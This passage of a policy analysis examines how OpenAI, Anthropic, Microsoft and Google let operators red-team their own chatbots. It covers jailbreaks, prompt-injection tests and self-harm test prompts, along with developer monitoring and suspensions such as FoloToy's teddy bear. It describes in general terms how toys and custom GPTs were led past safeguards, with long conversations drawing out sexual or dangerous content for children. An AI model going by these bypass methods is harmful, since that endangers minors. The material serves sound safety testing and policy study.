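| Newest flagship model | OpenAI | Choice of model |

None of these eight measures is a test. Both lists are open-ended, so an operator could add testing, and it would be hard to choose a sensible filter without trying it. But an operator could implement all eight and never find out whether they work. For instance, it might turn on a filter that blocks descriptions of self-harm without discovering that the filter allows a plan for eating 600 calories a day.

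Anthropic's child safety guidance for developers deals mainly with sexual abuse and exploitation. Anthropic makes every operator responsible for safeguards against these, including operators whose products aren't meant for children. It suggests tools for detecting abuse images, such as *hash matching*, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded picture with fingerprints of known abuse images. It also points smaller companies to Pathways, a free programme from the Tech Coalition, an industry group. Pathways provides templates for a child-safety programme.

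If the homework company let pupils upload photographs of their worksheets, it would need Anthropic's advice on detecting, blocking and reporting child sexual abuse material, because somebody will eventually upload an image that isn't a worksheet. In the United States, a platform that knows of apparent child sexual abuse material must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. Anthropic doesn't require any particular supplier or design, and it accepts that the right approach depends on the platform's size, features and location. Its suggestions don't include a test before launch.

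### What an audit could check

Both companies can audit organisations that serve minors, but OpenAI is stricter about proof. A customer that fails "to demonstrate compliance" may get a warning, and it can lose API access for repeated or serious failures. So the homework company needs to be able to show that it complies, even if OpenAI hasn't found a fault. Anthropic may first ask an organisation to adopt the missing safeguards.

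Neither company explains in its guidance how much notice an operator would get of an audit, who would carry it out or which records the operator would have to produce. Anthropic has a firmer basis for asking questions because its Commercial Terms require customers to cooperate with reasonable requests for information about their compliance with the Usage Policy. Those requests might cover existing test results, but the requirement doesn't oblige customers to create any.

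An auditor could check most of the listed safeguards in an hour by looking at the sign-up page, the filter settings and the notice that tells pupils they are talking to AI. OpenAI's actual requirement is that the content be "age appropriate", which is much harder to check. The auditor would have to read conversations, try out the chatbot or rely on tests the company had already run.

OpenAI's privacy rules make the homework company's own tests more important. The company needs zero data retention for its 12-year-olds, so OpenAI won't have their conversations on file, and the company may not want to keep years of children's messages either. Test transcripts avoid this problem because teachers and engineers play the pupils. A folder with 300 syllabus questions, 160 attacks, the chatbot's replies and a note of each fix would be good evidence of reasonable steps, and the company could hand it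 over without revealing any child's messages.

Neither set of guidance includes audit results or the number of audits carried out. Outsiders therefore can't judge from these documents how often the developers audit operators, or whether an operator that has never tested would fail an audit. OpenAI suspended the toymaker FoloToy in 2025 after a consumer group published its own tests of the company's talking teddy bear.

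## Whether the rules allow operators to attack their own applications

A record of test attacks and the chatbot's replies would help the homework company if OpenAI audited the company, but making one requires sending the chatbot messages that a usage policy may forbid. Developers write these policies to stop people from getting harmful material out of a model. Testers try to get that material out too, and the developer's monitoring software can't detect that they have a good reason.

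Suppose a teacher is testing how the chatbot handles self-harm. She might pose as a 13-year-old and write that she has been hurting herself and hasn't told anyone. She might also ask directly for harmful information, or try a jailbreak after the chatbot refuses. The disclosure is probably the most important test, because real pupils are most likely to send that message, and it is hardly an attack. The rules cause more trouble for the direct request and the jailbreak.

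### Bans on bypassing safeguards

Anthropic bars users from intentionally bypassing the guardrails in its products without its prior authorisation. The ban includes "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs", with jailbreaking and prompt injection as examples. OpenAI bans "circumventing our safeguards" and "unsolicited safety testing", and both bans were already in its October 2025 policy. In its Gemini API terms, Google forbids even attempting to bypass the features that block harmful content.

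All three companies also advise operators to attack their own applications. OpenAI recommends red teaming before launch to uncover "policy-violating behavior". In its documentation, Anthropic tells operators to test their agents with injected instructions, although its policy requires authorisation for prompt injection. Google tells testers to work from a list of what a product must not do, and offers its *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) as an example. That policy bans "manipulating the model to contravene our policies".

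The conflict is smaller than it looks, because these bans protect the developer's safeguards, and the operator has separate safeguards of its own. If a tester persuades the homework company's chatbot to give an answer before a hint, the tester has bypassed only the company's instruction. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement supports this reading, since it forbids bypassing safety mitigations "for the Services", which means what OpenAI supplies. But the chatbot's refusal to give harmful information about self-harm comes largely from the developer's training, so the company's permission is least clear for some of its most serious tests.

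Under the same clause, the customer must not permit its end users to bypass OpenAI's mitigations. "Permit" probably doesn't cover a trick the customer has never heard of, but the customer can't do much to stop pupils from jailbreaking the chatbot until it knows whether they can. A breach could also be expensive, because a customer that breaks this clause loses the protection the agreement normally gives both sides against claims for indirect losses, such as lost profits.

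OpenAI doesn't define "unsolicited". The word most naturally describes testing that nobody with authority asked for, and here the company ordered the test and OpenAI recommended it. OpenAI's Service Terms, which override the main agreement in a conflict, tell customers to follow documentation that includes the red-teaming page. OpenAI could reply that recommending a test doesn't lift the ban on circumventing safeguards. The company has the better argument, because red teaming has little point if it never tries to get past a safeguard.

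OpenAI also says that customers may use its models for "model evaluation and benchmarking", but this permission is part of a passage about training other models and applies only within the limits set there. Under one of those limits, a customer may score its chatbot's replies but may not later use those scores to train a model meant to replace OpenAI's.

### Exceptions for testing

Microsoft has the clearest exception. Its code of conduct lets customers provide, generate and collect content that would otherwise break the code, if they do so to evaluate and improve safety systems and applications for their own use. Customers may also test Microsoft's generative AI services, as far as its Penetration Testing Rules of Engagement allow. A penetration test is an authorised attack on a computer system to find its weaknesses.

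Without the exception, even the teacher's disclosure might break Microsoft's rules, because they apply to inputs as well as outputs and prohibit content that "describes" self-injury. Microsoft also says that sending harmful content to Azure AI Content Safety, its filtering service, isn't a violation in itself if the customer uses the service as intended. The chatbot's operator could therefore check whether the filter catches a message before testing the whole chatbot.

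Microsoft lets customers use harmful content from a test only for internal evaluation and reporting, and they must still follow any laws on keeping, destroying or reporting it. If a school's contract entitles it to the test results, the company that ran the test could share the scores and a description of each fault, but it should be wary of handing over transcripts that contain harmful replies.

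Anthropic's exception covers security research and testing on systems that the tester owns or operates. The exception applies only to the section it appears in, on breaking into computers and networks, and the ban on jailbreaking is in a different section. The homework company could use Claude to check whether a stranger can get into its pupils' accounts. The company can't safely rely on the exception to jailbreak its chatbot, because it doesn't own the model inside the chatbot.

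Anthropic doesn't explain in the policy how to get authorisation for a jailbreak test. Customers can apply to its programmes for adjusted safeguards in cybersecurity and the life sciences, but the policy doesn't mention a programme for self-harm. An operator could try asking at the email address the policy gives for reporting harmful outputs.

Another of Anthropic's rules bans "sustained and needless" abuse of its models. A tester might insult the chatbot for twenty messages to see whether it insults her back. Her abuse would be sustained, but she could fairly say that it isn't needless because it is part of a test.

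OpenAI may grant exceptions to "specific partners" case by case, after reviewing the partner, the proposed use and the safeguards. It gives national security work as an example, and may require written terms for an approved use. A six-person company can ask for an exception, but OpenAI doesn't appear to have designed the process for routine tests of a homework chatbot.

Google says it may make exceptions on educational or scientific grounds, among others, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm. A safety test could qualify, but Google doesn't say how to apply. According to the site ConductAtlas, Google's general terms of service ban jailbreaking except in Google's authorised safety and bug testing programmes. Those terms may not apply to operators, because most of Google's developer API products have their own terms, according to its *List of services & service-specific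 additional terms*. The Gemini API terms contain no exception for testing.

### Self-harm tests under each set of rules

The teacher's direct request is hardest to reconcile with Anthropic's policy, which bans promoting or facilitating self-harm and gives "soliciting methods" as an example. Her wording fits that example whatever her purpose, even though she isn't promoting anything.

Google bans generating content that facilitates self-harm. Testing a model with the teacher's request therefore produces banned content only if the model complies, which is also when the test finds a dangerous fault.

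OpenAI bans promoting or facilitating self-harm and, separately, exposing minors to graphic self-harm content. An adult posing as a pupil does not expose a minor to such content, so the company testing its application should use adult testers, not pupils.

In the table, Google's row assumes a version of the chatbot for adult evening classes, because Google doesn't allow the original.

| Developer | Disclosure of self-harm | Direct request for harmful information | Attempt to get past a refusal |
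|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Allowed under the exception | Allowed under the exception | Allowed for the company's own safety systems; penetration-testing rules govern tests of Microsoft's services |
| OpenAI | Allowed | Probably allowed, since OpenAI recommends such testing | Arguable, since the advice and the ban conflict |
| Anthropic | Allowed | Needs authorisation on a literal reading | Needs authorisation |
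| Google | Allowed | Risky, because a harmful reply would break the policy | Barred unless Google makes an exception |

A company that downloads one of Meta's models faces less practical risk when it attacks its own application, because it has no account to lose. A company that uses Muse Spark through Meta's API could lose its account, so it should check whether the terms ban bypassing safeguards before it starts testing.

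### If monitoring flags a test

OpenAI says in *Our commitment to community safety* that it uses automated systems to analyse content and behaviour for signs of policy violations. A company about to launch may look especially suspicious to such a system. If the homework company has sent only its 300 syllabus questions and 160 attacks, more than a third of its traffic is hostile. Once the chatbot handles 10,000 conversations a day, the same attacks would make up less than 2% of a day's traffic.

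The company can't solve this by labelling each prompt as a test, because the label might make the model answer differently from how it would answer a pupil.

Google gives the fullest description of what happens after a flag. Under its *Abuse monitoring* guidelines for the Gemini API, Google keeps prompts, context and outputs for 55 days, and authorised employees may review flagged content and correct a mistaken classification. Google may then email the customer to understand its use case, and may also limit or suspend access. It closes accounts only as a last resort, and a customer facing suspension or closure gets a link to appeal. On its cloud platform, Google may also ask a customer to clarify flagged prompts. An operator that can reply with a dated test plan should have a good chance of keeping its account, though Google doesn't promise to ask before it acts.

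OpenAI promises to make reasonable efforts to notify a customer before suspending it, but can skip the notice where reasonably necessary. It also promises to cooperate in restoring access once the customer has fixed the problem. Anthropic can act on suspicion, but says that running into one of its blocks isn't by itself a sign of a violation. Microsoft's exception would help a customer challenge a suspension but doesn't prevent one, because Microsoft decides at its sole discretion who has broken the code.

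A reseller may add its own rules. OpenRouter, which offers many developers' models through one API, asks customers to email it for approval before red teaming. In its *Red Teaming* documentation, OpenRouter warns that unapproved tests may get a customer banned by a model's provider or from the whole platform, and says that approval lets it coordinate with providers and keep the account from being flagged. It also warns that some safety classifiers check prompts as they pass through, even with zero data retention. The homework company therefore shouldn't assume that this setting hides its tests from monitoring, and it should keep its own transcripts in case it has to explain the tests.

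If the developer suspended the whole account during a school week, every pupil would lose the chatbot, so the company should write to the developer before testing with the test dates, the subjects covered and the testers' names. Running the tests in a separate project would keep them apart from live traffic, at least where the developer monitors each project separately, as Google partly does. The company shouldn't open a second account to hide the tests, because Anthropic bans creating multiple accounts to avoid detection.

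The policies and monitoring pages of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft and Google don't describe any case of the developer warning or suspending an operator for testing its own application. OpenRouter threatens bans on its page but doesn't report any. The lack of reported cases is weak evidence that such suspensions don't happen, since neither a developer nor a suspended customer has much reason to publicise one. The rules as written create a risk of suspension, but nobody can estimate its size from these documents.

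### Safe harbours for good-faith testing

A safe harbour is a promise that people who stay within certain limits won't face a penalty. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposes a legal safe harbour to protect independent researchers who test AI systems in good faith from lawsuits, and a technical one to protect their accounts from suspension. These researchers face much the same conflict as operators. Longpre and colleagues explain that usage policies generally prohibit inputs that draw out undesirable outputs, even where those outputs are legal. The developer can respond by closing the account or going to court.

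Operators probably need the legal protection less than researchers do. A researcher may publish findings that embarrass the developer, which gives the developer a motive to retaliate. The homework company mostly wants to fix its chatbot in private, and it pays the developer every month, so the developer would have little reason to sue it over 160 test messages.

Technical protection against suspension matters more to operators than to researchers, because a suspended operator may lose its whole product, while a researcher loses access to a subject of study. It should also be easier to arrange for operators, since the developer already has a contract with them and can ask what their applications do. The developer could let operators register testing projects and promise to contact them before suspending anything. Microsoft's exception already permits such tests, and Google already emails customers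 about their use case, which is a start on the procedure for contacting operators.

Someone who wants harmful material could claim to be testing a chatbot. A developer could reduce that risk by allowing tests only on subjects that fit the product. For example, a homework company has a good reason to test how its chatbot responds to messages about self-harm, but it would struggle to justify repeated questions about nerve agents.

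Requiring approval for every round of tests would also cause delays, because OpenAI advises operators to rerun their tests on every change. If the homework company edits its system prompt in the morning, it needs to rerun the attacks before pupils log in after school. Unless its permission covered repeat runs, the company would have to test late or without permission.

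## What developers do when operators break the rules

Developers usually act against an operator after their own software flags its traffic or after an outsider publishes a complaint about the operator's product. These flags and complaints can reveal harmful content or misuse, but not whether the operator tested its application before launch. No developer in the cases below gave missing tests as its reason for acting.

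### How developers detect violations

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes classifiers that run alongside live conversations. These are versions of Claude that Anthropic has prompted or trained to recognise specific kinds of violation. When a classifier flags a conversation, Anthropic can immediately add instructions to the system prompt to make Claude answer more cautiously. In a narrow set of cases, it can stop Claude from answering. Anthropic also investigates patterns of violations and may then warn the customer or, in severe cases, close the account.

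Some misuse is visible only across many conversations. To find possible cyberattacks, for example, Anthropic uses software to summarise individual interactions, then looks for worrying patterns in the summaries. It also compares an account's activity with typical use and looks into unusual spikes. A homework chatbot that goes from 50 conversations a day to 10,000 on the first day of term would presumably produce such a spike.

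These measures can affect an operator's tests. If an attack on the chatbot triggers Anthropic's extra instructions, the company is testing its chatbot with added protection that Anthropic could later change. Anthropic's *Our Approach to User Safety* adds that users who repeatedly break the rules may temporarily get stricter filters. If Anthropic treats operators' accounts the same way, a company that sends 160 attacks in a test might find its chatbot refusing ordinary biology questions the next day.

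OpenAI's safety identifiers help it distinguish one misbehaving user from an operator's other users. The homework company would hash each pupil's username or email address, turning it into a fixed code, and send the code with each of that pupil's requests. For visitors who haven't logged in, it can send a session ID instead. If OpenAI detects abuse, it can give the company the code, and the company can look up the pupil. OpenAI says this reduces the chance that one user's misuse will disrupt access for everyone else. The identifier doesn't carry over between APIs, so a voice version of the chatbot would have to send it separately.

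A user identifier is much less useful when the application is at fault. If the chatbot recommends a crash diet to a pupil who asked about school lunches, the identifier points to the pupil, who did nothing wrong.

OpenAI also advises operators to give users an easy way to report problems, such as an email address, and to have a person monitor it. A parent's complaint would then reach the homework company first. The developer may not hear about the problem unless the parent, a journalist or a consumer group reports it directly or makes it public.

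A developer couldn't tell which operators had tested their applications by counting harmful replies. Suppose a large company has tested its chatbot well, and 0.01% of its million daily conversations go wrong. A small company has tested nothing, and 1% of its thousand daily conversations go wrong. The large company's chatbot produces 100 harmful replies a day, and the small company's produces 10. A developer that compared failure rates would correctly suspect the small company, but it still wouldn't know whether that company had skipped its tests or had tested and missed the fault.

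Developers could search old logs for signs that an operator tested its application before launch. However, engineers trying out a half-built product send much the same traffic as testers, and OpenAI stores no conversations when an operator has zero data retention.

### FoloToy's teddy bear

In November 2025, the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of several AI toys. One was Kumma, a $99 talking teddy bear made by the Singapore-based company FoloToy. Kumma ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but customers could choose another model through a website.

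Landymore reports in *AI Teddy Bear Back on the Market After Getting Caught*, an article for the technology site Futurism, that the faults differed between models. With a model from the French company Mistral, Kumma told the testers where to find knives, pills and matches, and how to light a match. With GPT-4o, it explained sexual fetishes and asked the supposed child which would be the most fun to explore.

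Landymore reported in *Another AI-Powered Children's Toy Just Got Caught Having Wildly Inappropriate Conversations* that PIRG's testers needed about ten minutes to get Kumma to discuss sexual topics. Someone at FoloToy would probably have found the problem by posing as a persistent child for fifteen minutes. It isn't publicly known whether anyone there tried this before launch.

OpenAI suspended FoloToy a day after PIRG published its findings, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*, and didn't disclose the terms. OpenAI spokesperson Gaby Raila confirmed the suspension to NPR, Michigan Public (2025) reported. OpenAI's stated reason was a violation of its policies, which forbid any use of its services to "exploit, endanger, or sexualize anyone under 18 years old". Its statement didn't mention testing.

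Fox Business' *Watchdog group warns AI teddy bear discusses sexually explicit content, dangerous activities* reports that OpenAI also said it monitors and enforces these rules for every operator using its API. But OpenAI announced the suspension only after PIRG's report. This timing suggests that its monitoring missed Kumma's conversations or that it didn't act on them. FoloToy told PIRG that it didn't use OpenAI's filters and had built its own moderation system.

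FoloToy first promised to withdraw only Kumma and then stopped selling all its products, Futurism reported. Chief executive Larry Wang said the company was conducting an internal safety audit, according to CP24's *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended after it gave advice on BDSM* (2025). FoloToy resumed selling Kumma less than two weeks after the suspension, following what it called "a full week of rigorous review, testing, and reinforcement".

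FoloToy checked its own changes before it resumed selling the toy. It says in *Building AI Toys for Families* that it strengthened its content rules, restricted topics further and updated its safeguards, but it doesn't name an outside reviewer who approved these changes before sales resumed. RJ Cross, who co-wrote PIRG's report, thought a week was a little short but said the real question was whether the toys now performed better.

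PIRG retested Kumma and reported in December that the toy no longer explained how to light matches or discussed kinks. FoloToy quotes PIRG's phrase "better behaved" and presents the result as outside validation. The retest is good evidence that FoloToy fixed the faults PIRG had found, but PIRG published it only after the toy was back on sale. ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* reports that Kumma did better in PIRG's 2026 tests than in the previous year's.

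It isn't clear how much of the improvement came from FoloToy's safeguards, because the company also appears to have changed the model. According to AFP, FoloToy said on its website that Kumma now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. But Landymore found two versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.1 among the options on FoloToy's website and inferred that OpenAI had lifted the suspension (*OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*). Neither OpenAI nor FoloToy confirmed this.

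### Whether a suspended operator can come back

OpenAI contradicted that inference in March 2026, when it told PIRG that FoloToy still had no access. At the time, FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1. Landymore suggests in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that FoloToy's claim may have been false, or that the company may have been using either a model that OpenAI lets anyone download or a new account under another name.

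Opening a new account would have been easy. PIRG's researchers went through sign-up at five developers, and OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked how they planned to use its models and whether their product was for minors. The researchers then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, each in less than 15 minutes.

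PIRG also found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use Google's Gemini models, despite Google's ban on products for minors. It found more than 20 toys running on OpenAI's technology, according to Gadget Review's *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. Some of those may comply with OpenAI's rules, which allow products for children. But a developer that doesn't ask what an operator is building can't easily tell which accounts to check.

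An operator can also reach a model through a middleman. Since 20 November 2026, services that give others direct access to OpenAI's models have needed the company's approval, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Adds Review and Approval Before Direct Model Access* (2026). This may help OpenAI trace a suspended customer who returns through a reseller. Applications that only build a model into their own features don't need this approval, so Kumma and the homework chatbot normally wouldn't have to pass a check before launch.

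### Other suspensions

In an earlier case, in January 2024, OpenAI suspended Delphi, a start-up which had built a bot imitating Dean Phillips, then a candidate for the Democratic presidential nomination. OpenAI cited its bans on political campaigning and on impersonating people without their consent. More testing wouldn't have made the bot acceptable, because its purpose was to imitate Phillips.

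In April 2026, Anthropic suspended the Claude account of Peter Steinberger, who created OpenClaw, a program that lets people use an AI agent through apps such as WhatsApp. In its email to him, Anthropic cited "suspicious signals" and a violation of the Usage Policy, according to Mint's *Anthropic blocks OpenClaw's founder from accessing Claude AI, reverses decision in hours*. Anthropic restored his account a few hours later.

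Anthropic didn't publicly explain the suspension. Steinberger thought he had triggered it by trying to get a Claude feature to work with OpenClaw. If he was right, Anthropic's systems flagged an engineer for trying out his own software, which is almost the opposite of punishing someone for not testing. Anthropic had also announced that week that it was barring platforms like OpenClaw because they strained its infrastructure, so its concern may have had nothing to do with safety. Steinberger is well known and posted about the ban publicly, so a six-person company can't count on the same quick reversal.

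机器之心's *突发：OpenAI开始大规模封号* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology outlet, mentions a slower reversal. OpenAI closed a security researcher's account for "Cyber Abuse" after he reverse-engineered software (took it apart to see how it worked). It restored the account 11 days later and apologised, saying it had never banned reverse engineering. A similar mistake could leave the homework company's pupils without their chatbot for two school weeks.

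The same article covers a wave of complaints on 8 November 2026 from people who said that OpenAI had closed their accounts. Many of them had reportedly resold API credit, shared accounts or turned a subscription into an unofficial API, although some denied doing any of this. OpenAI had not commented when the article appeared, so the posts are weak evidence of what happened. According to 机器之心, customers appeal through a link in the suspension email, but some of these people said they had never received one, which would prevent them from appealing that way.

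| Operator or user | Date | Trigger | Sanction and stated ground | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | January 2024 | A bot imitating a candidate | Suspension for a prohibited use | Delphi took the bot offline |
| FoloToy | November 2025 | PIRG's tests | Suspension for a prohibited result | Toy back on sale in under two weeks; OpenAI said in March 2026 that access was still revoked |
| Peter Steinberger | April 2026 | "Suspicious signals" | Loss of access for an unspecified policy violation | Access restored within hours |
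| Security researcher | Before November 2026 | Reverse engineering | Account closed for "Cyber Abuse" | Apology and access restored after 11 days |

Shops can also act against a product. In December 2025, PIRG reported that the Alilo Smart AI Bunny, sold for children aged three and over, would discuss sexual fetishes after about 20 minutes. The toy's maker claimed that it used a smaller version of GPT-4o. In November 2026, PIRG reported that the bunny had failed again and that the GoLabs AI Panda had failed after 30 to 40 minutes. KERO's *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed their listings, but it doesn't mention any action by a model developer.

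Both toys at first behaved as if they were talking to a child, but lost that context as the conversation went on. An operator that tested such a toy with 1,000 separate questions might have found no failures. The panda also remembered earlier conversations, and switching it off and on didn't restore its safeguards. Its maker would therefore have needed to test a toy that an older child had already used, as well as a new one.

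### What developers publish about enforcement

Developers publish more about malicious users than about operators whose products fail. Dagens' *OpenAI Blocks Suspected Russian Propaganda Network Exploiting AI* summarises a case from OpenAI's threat report of 26 February 2026. OpenAI banned ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian project, for producing social media posts in three languages. One prompt produced seven draft posts, and the network published six of them. OpenAI also shared information about the network with other companies.

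Anthropic also publishes threat reports. They are useful to people who track propaganda or hacking, but they cover deliberate misuse, so the homework company can't learn from them how OpenAI or Anthropic treats an operator whose chatbot gives bad advice by accident. In its 2025 post on safeguards, Anthropic describes its warnings and account closures but doesn't say how many there had been.

A total for closed accounts wouldn't be much more helpful. If a developer reported, say, 200,000 closures and 3,000 successful appeals, nearly all of those cases might involve spammers. An operator would need separate figures for businesses with live applications, broken down by reason for closure.

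The Foundation Model Transparency Index, from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM), measures how much developers disclose. The December 2025 edition has 100 indicators, each worth one point. Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report* gives these scores on the indicators closest to enforcement:

| Indicator | What earns the point | Meta's score |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation for responsible use | Guidance for operators, or a statement that there is none | 1 |
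| Permitted, restricted and prohibited uses | A rough description of at least two of the three | 1 |
| Misuse incident reporting | How to report misuse, how fast the developer replies and whether it publishes results | 0 |
| Enforcement process | How the developer detects, reviews and responds to violations, or a statement that it doesn't | 0 |
| Enforcement frequency | Figures such as violations or actions taken, or a statement that it doesn't enforce its policy | 0 |

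Meta gets credit for telling operators what the rules are, but not for explaining how it enforces them. The standard for explaining enforcement is fairly low, since Stanford CRFM accepts a reasonable attempt to describe most of the process, but a single line reserving the right to close accounts doesn't meet it.

These scores measure only what developers disclose about enforcement. A developer that publicly admitted it never enforced its policy would get both enforcement points, while one that enforced it strictly in secret would get neither. Meta's zeros therefore don't show that it leaves violations unpunished. Meta can't see the traffic of downloaded models, but it could disclose how little it can monitor them.

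Stanford CRFM's example of an answer that would earn full marks for enforcement frequency is a quarterly report that counts violations by category of prohibited use and lists the action taken. Such a report could show that 30 operators had endangered children without showing how many of them had tested their products.

### Why missing tests rarely come up

Only Microsoft appears to impose a general duty to test, so it is not very surprising that there are no public cases of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta acting against an operator for failing to test.

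The lack of one at Microsoft is slightly more informative. But Microsoft has little reason to ask a customer about its tests until something goes wrong, and by then it could suspend the customer for the harmful output without mentioning the tests.

Developers may also act privately. If a developer suspended 20 operators a year for not testing, and each case had a 5% chance of becoming public, the chance that none became public would be 0.95^20, or about 36%. With 100 suspensions, it would fall to about 0.6%. So the absence of public cases is fairly good evidence against frequent suspensions, but only if at least a few would normally reach the press. If operators almost never talk about them, because they are embarrassed or hope to get their accounts back, there could be hundreds of unreported suspensions.

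The homework company is unlikely to lose its account straight away for skipping its tests, since there is no known case of that happening. The risk comes later, if the chatbot gives a pupil a dangerous answer and a parent posts a screenshot.

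## Evidence on whether operators test as they are told

No published study appears to check directly whether operators did the testing a developer told them to do. Researchers have instead audited finished applications, searched public code for tests and interviewed people who build products. Their results suggest that most teams do some testing, but adversarial tests are rare in public code.

### Audits of custom GPTs

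A custom GPT is a chatbot that someone sets up inside ChatGPT with written instructions, uploaded files and connections to other services. Its builder can publish it in OpenAI's GPT Store after OpenAI reviews it. *Towards Safer Chatbots* (Rodriguez, Seymour and colleagues, 2025) tested 782 custom GPTs against three of OpenAI's rules for builders, which prohibited romantic companions, breaches of other people's privacy and academic dishonesty.

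The researchers searched the store for words such as "girlfriend", "hacking" and "homework". GPT-4o read each GPT's title and description and wrote requests that might lead that GPT to break the relevant rule. The researchers sent five direct requests to each GPT. GPT-4o judged the replies against a more detailed version of the rule, which the researchers had written because OpenAI's wording was too brief for consistent marking. A GPT failed if any of its replies broke the rule.

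By this standard, 459 of the 782 GPTs failed, or 58.7%. The failure rate was 98.0% for romantic GPTs, about two-thirds for academic ones and 7.4% for cybersecurity ones. The overall figure depends on which words the researchers searched for, so it isn't an estimate for the whole store. The academic result is the most relevant to the homework company. One popular GPT wrote a complete university essay on request, although its builder advertised it only for searching and summarising documents.

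To check the automated judge, the researchers compared its verdicts with one person's labels on 40 exchanges. The two agreed on all but one (97.5%), but with a sample that small, the judge's true error rate could be as high as about 11%. A GPT failed if any of its five replies was judged unacceptable, so a judge that wrongly flagged 2.5% of acceptable replies would fail about 12% of the GPTs whose replies were all acceptable (1 − 0.975^5). False alarms were probably rarer than that in the cybersecurity group, where only 7.4% of GPTs failed in total. They are unlikely to explain most of the failures in the other two groups, unless the judge was much less accurate there.

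People also found some replies hard to judge. Three of the researchers labelled 30 exchanges and measured their agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Their agreement was 0.826 for direct requests but only 0.126 for deceptive ones, such as those disguised as fiction. They therefore left deceptive requests out of the main audit, which makes it milder than the red teaming that developers recommend. Rodriguez and colleagues consider their failure rates a lower bound for this reason.

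*Beyond Single-Policy* (2026) found a similar problem when it tested reconstructions of organisations' chatbots against combinations of those organisations' rules. Its estimated error rates varied with the family of models judging the replies, and even strong human annotators found the replies hard to judge. An exact failure rate from an automated audit is therefore less trustworthy than a comparison in which the same judge marks both sides.

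### How much of the failure came from the base model

Rodriguez and colleagues were able to make such a comparison for 688 of the 782 GPTs by sending the same requests to ordinary ChatGPT running GPT-4.

| | GPT-4 alone failed | GPT-4 alone passed |
|---|---|---|
| Custom GPT failed | 348 | 34 |
| Custom GPT passed | 14 | 292 |

Of the 382 custom GPTs that failed, 348 (91%) failed on requests that GPT-4 also failed. The other 34 failed only with the builder's configuration. The results for GPT-4o were almost identical. Some of the differences may be due to chance, because a model's replies vary from run to run.

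The researchers conclude that most violations come from the base model, which makes it hard for builders to comply. That is probably right for essays but less convincing for romance, because OpenAI's rule prohibited GPTs "dedicated to" romantic companionship. A GPT that its builder named and configured as a girlfriend fits that description, while ChatGPT doesn't fit it just by going along with one affectionate request.

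In the 362 cases where GPT-4 failed, only 14 GPTs passed, or about 4%. If a builder had asked their GPT for a whole essay, seen it comply and fixed the instructions, it should be among these 14. The low number suggests that few builders found and corrected the model's faults. But some may have tested their GPTs and been pleased with the essay, and the builders of romantic GPTs mostly got what they wanted.

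Cost probably isn't what stops builders from testing. Generating the requests and judging the replies for all 782 GPTs cost $10.06, or about a cent per GPT, not counting the researchers' time. Many builders may never have seen OpenAI's advice on red teaming, because they can make a custom GPT through a graphical interface without opening the API documentation. The audit is therefore better evidence about hobbyists and small publishers than about companies that build on the API.

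### Other audits of the GPT Store

A later audit, *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem* (2025), counted how many kinds of attack each GPT was vulnerable to. This is closer to the testing that OpenAI recommends, but it still measures how each GPT behaves rather than what its builder did before launch.

Some custom GPTs break the rules by design, as Delphi's imitation of a political candidate did, so testing wouldn't make them compliant. *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) examined 1,000 GPTs and found one called "Slot Machine Scout", which offered gambling services.

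*An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) compared the data collected by 4,592 Actions, the connections through which GPTs use other services, with their privacy policies. Only 5.8% clearly disclosed their data collection. Outsiders could check this documentation requirement because privacy policies are public. They can't check testing in the same way, because developers don't generally require operators to publish their test results.

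### Tests in public code

Open-source projects often publish their tests alongside their code. In *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026) reviewed 157 agent projects on the code-sharing site GitHub as they stood in May 2026. Each project had at least 100 stars, which are users' public bookmarks. The researchers read the documentation, code, settings and tests, and sorted the tests into four overlapping categories.

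| Kind of test | Example | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional | Does the program save a user's settings? | 137 (87.3%) |
| Security or safety | Does a browser agent stay off prohibited sites? | 95 (60.5%) |
| Evaluation, benchmark or red-team-like | Does the agent choose the right tools over several steps? | 78 (49.7%) |
| Prompt injection, jailbreak or other adversarial | Does hostile text in a file redirect the agent? | 8 (5.1%) |

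Most projects test something, but only about one in 20 visibly tests against prompt injection or similar attacks. Among projects that Dai and colleagues considered exposed to manipulation through outside material, 97.8% had no adversarial test for it. Anthropic recommends that operators run this kind of test before deploying an agent.

The 5.1% is a rough count. The researchers didn't measure how often reviewers agreed while developing the categories, and the boundaries are debatable. They count the project browser-use as lacking adversarial tests, although it checks that misleading web addresses don't get past its list of allowed sites. One of their examples of an adversarial test partly checks that a program rejects malformed file paths, which the program can do without calling a model. The sample also includes OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, which belong to model developers rather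 than to operators who received someone else's advice.

*An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined unit tests, which each check one small part of a program. It covered 439 applications and 39 frameworks, the toolkits people use to build agents. More than 70% of the testing effort went to predictable parts, such as tools and workflows, and less than 5% went to the part in which the model plans what to do. Prompts appeared in about 1% of tests.

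That 1% is a share of tests, not of applications. If the homework company had 500 unit tests and five each ran 100 pupils' questions through the system prompt, prompts would appear in 1% of its tests, and the company might still have tested its prompt well. But the finding does show that programmers put most of their testing effort into other parts of their applications. A test is much easier to write for a calculator, which always gives the same answer, than for a chatbot that words its hints differently each time.

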